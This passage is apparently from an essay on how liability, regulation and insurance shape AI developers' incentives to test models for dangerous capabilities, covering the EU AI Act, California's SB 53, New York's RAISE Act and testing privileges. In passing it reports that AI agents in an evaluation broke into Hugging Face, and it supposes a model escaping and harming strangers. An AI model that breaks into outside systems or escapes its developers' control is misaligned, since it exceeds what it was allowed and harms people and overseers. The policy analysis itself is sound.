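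The best evidence that companies respond to these incentives comes from toxic products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wagner argued that the rules of causation reward manufacturers for not studying the long-term effects of what they sell. A sick person has to prove that the chemical can cause the disease, and there may be no proof if the manufacturer never studied the question. Margaret Berger, another legal scholar, made a similar argument the same year, explaining in a passage Ramakrishnan cites why a company can have sound business reasons not to investigate its products' dangers or publish what it finds. Berger wanted courts to stop requiring proof that a product can cause a disease and to hold companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose its risks.

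In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency examined nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies produced or imported in the greatest quantities. Only 7% had a full set of publicly available basic toxicity data, and 43% had no such data at all. These figures fit Wagner's argument, but they do not show that fear of lawsuits caused the gaps. Tests cost money, and federal law did not generally require companies to test an existing chemical to keep selling it, so some companies may have skipped the tests simply to avoid the expense.

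The tobacco industry provides a more direct example. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a researcher at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to get nicotine. The company closed his laboratory in 1984. In 1994 he told a congressional committee that managers had worried about how the findings would affect lawsuits by smokers. His account concerns a single company, but it fits the theory's prediction that companies stop research when the results could help plaintiffs.

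Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws do not require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and that companies that do so face extra regulation. When the stakes are high, she wrote, companies will also invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. An AI developer's own safety framework can create a similar disincentive to test, because a high score on a dangerous-capability test commits the company to expensive safeguards that a low score would not require.

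Still, an AI developer would find it harder than a chemical company to remain ignorant. It can take decades to learn whether a solvent causes cancer, but AISI reported results on a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the model's announcement. Once a model is on sale, researchers, customers and competitors can all look for dangerous abilities. A developer that declines to test may learn of them from somebody else within weeks, but criminals can use the model in the meantime.

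The short time needed for testing also makes one proposed remedy more practical for AI. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning about widespread harms. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a company to pay for the research it should have done. Research on a chemical might produce an answer only after most of the victims had fallen ill, but for a model still on sale, a court could have results within weeks.

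### What AI developers do under legal threat

No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers test or disclose less when they fear lawsuits. Such a study would be hard to do because companies rarely announce a decision not to test.

Court filings offer some indirect evidence. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI relied on its testing of GPT-4o and a safety scorecard it had published. Its lawyers evidently thought records of testing would help its defence.

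Plaintiffs have so far also focused on what developers failed to test. Several families besides the Raines allege that OpenAI cut short its evaluation of GPT-4o, and one complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing this. If such claims succeed, developers will have a reason to test longer. But the Raines also allege that OpenAI released the model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. A company could respond to that claim by listening to its researchers, or by discouraging them from putting their objections in writing.

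OpenAI has continued to publish alarming results since the Raines sued, including its finding that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the fear of lawsuits has not stopped publication altogether. This is weak evidence about testing, because nobody outside the company knows which tests it considered and dropped. Developers also have a commercial reason to measure hacking skill, because some customers want to buy it, but they have no such reason to measure whether a model can help make a pathogen.

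### Customers, reputation and insurers

Customers demand testing most strongly when they are the ones at risk. A bank that plans to give an AI agent access to its accounts will want to know how often the agent misbehaves, and a developer that cannot answer will lose the sale. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that market forces add to the pressure from liability for accidents involving a company's own product, and for small risks generally. Market forces do much less to prevent a catastrophe that harms strangers, such as the victims of a criminal who uses a model, most of whom were never the developer's customers.

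Reputation affects more than sales, and negligence suits affect it more than strict liability suits do. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability in malpractice cases, although it would have made doctors easier to sue successfully. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* explains that insurance pays the damages but cannot restore a doctor's reputation. A negligence trial examines whether the doctor could have avoided the harm and how she compares with her colleagues, and future patients may learn what it finds. A strict liability trial mainly establishes that the treatment caused the injury, which reveals little about her competence.

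Fluet and Mungan reach a similar result with a formal model in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*. They find that when courts do not normally hold defendants liable, the prospect of reputational damage weakens the case for strict liability.

A negligence trial would make public whether an AI developer had tested for the ability, what it found and what it did next. Under strict liability, the court would need to examine those questions only if the plaintiff sought punitive damages. Jacob and Shapira's argument therefore supports negligence as a way to reward testing, but only if the public hears about failures to test. Settlements often prevent that, as may have happened when the Character.AI litigation ended in January 2026. The same publicity also makes internal documents riskier to create, and a company may fear headlines about an alarming test report more than headlines about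 a missing one.

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence suits can reveal useful information, but objects to placing that burden on victims. If a chatbot has plainly malfunctioned, he thinks it may be wrong to put the victim's family through a long investigation for the public's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of carelessness even if the law doesn't require it, because such evidence increases their damages.

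Reputation is a weaker incentive to test when the harm would be shared across the industry. Trout warns that a disaster comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage every AI company's reputation. Each developer would suffer only part of that damage but would bear all the losses from delaying its own launch.

An insurer can require tests as a condition of cover, charge more for a model that does badly, and examine the results without publishing them. Trout lists cases in which insurers have audited companies, enforced safety codes and paid for research into safer methods. But in other cases insurers set premiums too low in an effort to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying only on paper or hiding information. Insurance also lowers what customers pay for their own carelessness, so it reduces harm overall only if insurers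 prevent more harm than the cover encourages.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers could be most useful for catastrophic risks if a few major developers shared one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. He does not expect this to happen unless governments require it. Such an insurer would have a direct interest in knowing about dangerous abilities because it would pay for any disaster they caused. Plaintiffs might still want its files.

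The most optimistic view, argued in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), is that thorough documentation already lowers a responsible developer's liability as well as improving safety. The paper cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure and make insurance easier to get. It contrasts this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where other researchers found that the nuclear industry's governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

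The judges and insurers are probably right about nuclear power, but nuclear accidents are easier to trace than harm from AI models. Everyone knows which reactor melted down, so an operator cannot hide the source by keeping fewer records, and the records it keeps can only help it show that it was careful. This matches the case in the example where victims can trace all the harm whether or not the developer tested, and there the developer has an incentive to test under both negligence and strict liability. By contrast, a hospital that has lost its network to an unknown attacker may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

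## Duties to test and protection for developers who test

If victims can rarely trace an attack to a particular model, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers only a weak reason to test. A legislature can instead require testing and fine developers that skip it, even if their models never harm anyone. The regulator then doesn't need to show what the developer knew about the model. It may still have to show a mental state, but only that the developer skipped the test on purpose or through carelessness.

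A less strict option is to keep testing voluntary and limit how plaintiffs and regulators can use bad results. Lenders and chemical companies have been subject to both testing requirements and protections of this kind for decades.

### Europe's duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer cannot be sure of that without testing, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the text as of July 27, 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed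 or will cross that threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

Article 55 then requires these developers to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reprints the July 2026 text, shows that these duties survived that year's amendments to the Act. Article 53, also reprinted there, requires developers to keep records of their tests and results and give them to regulators on request.

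Article 55 lists no tests. Most of the detail on testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other developers must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

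The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Testers must try to bring out as much of an ability as a realistic criminal could, so a single attempt without tools is not enough. The chapter also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, which comes closer than most requirements to covering abilities that nobody has thought to list.

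*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks these rules, gives misleading information or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

Intent or negligence here refers to the developer's breach of its duty, not to the model's gaining an ability. A developer that releases a model without testing its hacking skill has probably broken Article 55 even if the model turns out to have none. A developer that tested well but missed a new skill has probably committed no breach.

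The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted a similar fault requirement in data protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), it held that regulators could fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, but that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. The regulator does not have to show that any manager knew. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, a leading developer could hardly claim not to know that it had to test. The dispute would be over whether a competent team would have recognised the test as inadequate.

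A missed test could also support an injured person's claim. A patient hurt in a cyberattack could argue that Article 55 is one of the mandatory safety rules whose breach creates a presumption of defect under the new product liability directive. The developer would reply that Article 55 regulates the developer's conduct, not the product's safety. No court has decided the point.

The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty companies received them (TIC's en la Web, 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI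 Act*). No fine seems to have followed yet, and before imposing one the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The largest gap concerns unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as reaching the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so they may have been outside the Act. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report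 *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026).

### American laws on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of its internal use of models. With every new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

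SB 53 does not directly require a test. The developer must describe its approach to these assessments and then follow it, but the statute sets no minimum number of attempts or standard of elicitation. The attorney general could object to a framework that contained no real assessment, but a vague framework is still safer for the developer than a precise one. Illinois's SB 3444 had the same weakness.

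In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the coding model high for cybersecurity risk. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

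Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute specifies no mental state for most violations, so a developer that departs from its framework by honest mistake may be liable. A false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which is roughly a negligence standard. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a developer could argue that it did not have to assess the risk from an ability nobody expected.

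New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened.

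| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Yes, to the state of the art | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Only as the developer's own framework provides |
| Mental state for a penalty | Intent or negligence | None stated for most violations | None stated for most violations |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

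These American penalties are small. In the worked example of a developer deciding whether to test, the test alone cost $2 million. A breach could cost the developer more indirectly, because a jury in a negligence case might treat a broken promise to test as evidence of carelessness. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either statute by requiring annual outside audits.

Congress has passed no equivalent. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then. Federal policy has mostly opposed such regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge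 state AI laws in court.

### Reporting what a company happens to learn

American chemical law shows what can go wrong when companies must report risks but don't have to test for them. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), even if the company has not drawn that conclusion itself. The EPA treats the company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can understand its significance, so managers cannot delay the duty by leaving a report unread.

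The best-known case concerns DuPont and PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby but had not reported it. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

Section 8(e) applies only to information that a company has, so a company that runs no study has nothing to report. Critics therefore say that it discourages research, but the evidence is unclear. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to firms that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000. Companies had evidently kept testing their chemicals without reporting the results, but the amnesty could not show how many studies they had chosen not to run.

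The EPA could also order companies to test, but until Congress relaxed the rule in 2016, it generally had to show first that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it. It often needed the test results to justify ordering the tests. By the late 2000s it had required testing for only about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market. The AI Act avoids this problem because passing the computing threshold is enough to trigger the duty, even without evidence of danger.

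### Protecting the results of a test

US lending law takes the second approach, which is to reduce the legal risk of a bad result. A bank that wants to know whether its staff discriminate can send in pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with matching finances. A report showing discrimination would be strong evidence against the bank, but since 1996 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has barred regulators and applicants from obtaining such reports for discrimination claims under the Act.

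The privilege applies only if the test produces new information that the bank could not have got from its loan files. The bank loses the privilege if the results show that a violation probably occurred and it does not take appropriate corrective action. It also loses the privilege if it cites the results in its own defence. Plaintiffs can still obtain the loan files and find out that a test took place and what methods it used.

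A similar privilege would fit dangerous-capability tests fairly well. Test scores and transcripts would be new information, customer logs would remain available, and the corrective action would be adding safeguards or delaying release. A developer could not tell a jury that its testing was thorough, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, while keeping the results secret.

The privilege would hide evidence from victims, and how much that matters depends on the liability standard. A plaintiff who must prove recklessness has to show what the developer was aware of, and the test report may be the only proof. A plaintiff who only has to show that the model had the ability can have experts test it, provided that version still exists. A privilege for AI developers should therefore at least require them to preserve every version they release. Even then, the privilege would make it harder to win under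 any law that requires proof of awareness.

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations, but it has consistently opposed privileges for audit reports. Under its 1995 audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. Without a systematic audit, a company that meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction in that part. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and it does not stop victims from suing.

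The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA detected itself, and were often failures to file paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel later found that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them. Leniency seems to work as a supplement to enforcement rather than a replacement for it.

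This kind of leniency has little value to an AI developer unless supplying the model broke a rule. It could matter in export control, where a company can owe a civil penalty because its model turned out to have a listed ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security already reduces penalties for exporters that disclose their own violations.

### Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour offers more protection than either of these because it can remove liability altogether. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies and audited yearly. In exchange, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer in tort.

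Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, argues that courts are bad at handling misuse. Nobody sues the phone company when a criminal uses a telephone for fraud, because a telephone has too many uses. Intelligence has even more uses, and he doubts that a court could say which misuses a developer could not have been expected to foresee. He adds that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

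The comparison with the phone company is weak for a model that writes the attack code itself. The vaccine comparison undercuts his argument, because that programme compensates victims and his safe harbour would leave many victims with nothing. His worry about foreseeability is stronger. If juries treated every misuse as foreseeable, negligence would become close to strict liability without anyone having decided that it should.

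Under Ball's proposed safe harbour, a developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier found that it had broken the standards. It would remain liable when its own model escaped and harmed strangers, so the safe harbour would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Ball also suggests that protection could weaken or end above some level of damage, such as $500 million. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only in the largest disasters.

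Certified developers would therefore face a recklessness standard for unplanned capabilities. If a certified developer's tests honestly missed a model's hacking skill, the developer would owe nothing to a hospital that a criminal used the model to attack. Whether that is a fair exchange for testing depends on how good the tests are, and certifiers would compete for developers' business, which could lead them to accept weaker tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated mortgage securities were also paid by the companies whose products they judged, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

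Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But revoking a licence would be more disruptive the more developers the certifier covered, so officials might hesitate to punish the largest one. Requiring certifiers to publish their test methods would help, because outsiders could then see whether each one required a hundred attempts or only one.

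### When the test itself was a crime

None of these protections helps if running the test is illegal. A developer that wants to know whether its image generator can produce child abuse images would normally prompt it to produce some. In Britain, making such an image is a serious offence even if a computer generates it, and there is no general exception for testing. The government conceded the problem in November 2025, when its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* described companies as "legally blocked" from testing or facing "significant legal risk", which left developers unable to tell when their safeguards had failed.

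Developers could look for indirect signs that a model was able to make sexual images of children, such as whether it would make both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. But a model that can do both may or may not combine them, and a filter that nobody can lawfully test may not work. Because the law kept developers from testing directly, their ignorance was not a choice, and a rule that punished them for failing to test would have been unfair.

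The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Home Secretary create a defence for authorised testers. Section 111 covers testing whether a technology may be used to create prohibited material, and whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence can extend to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and to checks on whether a model gives advice about grooming children.

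Section 111 has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it only gives the minister a power to make regulations. Nobody can rely on the defence until Parliament approves them, and none appear to exist yet. The government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks of illegal images and look after the researchers who would have to see them, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

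Authorisation would permit testing but not require it. A campaigner quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted a duty requiring developers to use the provision. Such a duty would bring the British rule closer to Article 55.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child abuse images, though this offence is not yet in force. A person charged with possessing or supplying one has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is meant for offenders who optimise models for abuse. The Act has no exemption for developers, but the words "made or adapted" probably exclude a general model. The defence could still discourage a company that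 distributes other people's models from testing them, because a worrying result would give it cause to suspect and so remove the defence.

### Telling a good test from a bad one

A developer can meet a duty to test, or earn a reward for testing, by running the listed tests and filing the report while leaving the abilities that worry its own staff unexamined. The best evidence that such rules can still work comes from American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic waste, without telling them which measures to take. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that these factories cut their toxic releases more than others did, but only for about the first six years. Planning apparently turned up savings that managers had overlooked, and later became routine. AI changes so fast that outdated tests may be a bigger danger than routine testing, which is a good reason for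 Article 55 to require state-of-the-art testing instead of a fixed list of tests.

Someone then has to judge what the state of the art is. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Ball expects any central regulator to fall behind the technology and to attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens, so he wants several private bodies instead.

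A regulator can make developers pay for outside evaluators and compare one company's methods with another's, instead of running every test itself. AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a government body can test the strongest models competently if it hires the right people. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report catastrophic risks. Such channels and protections may help regulators more than another dozen evaluators would, since an engineer who watched a manager cancel a test knows something that no outside examination of the model would reveal.
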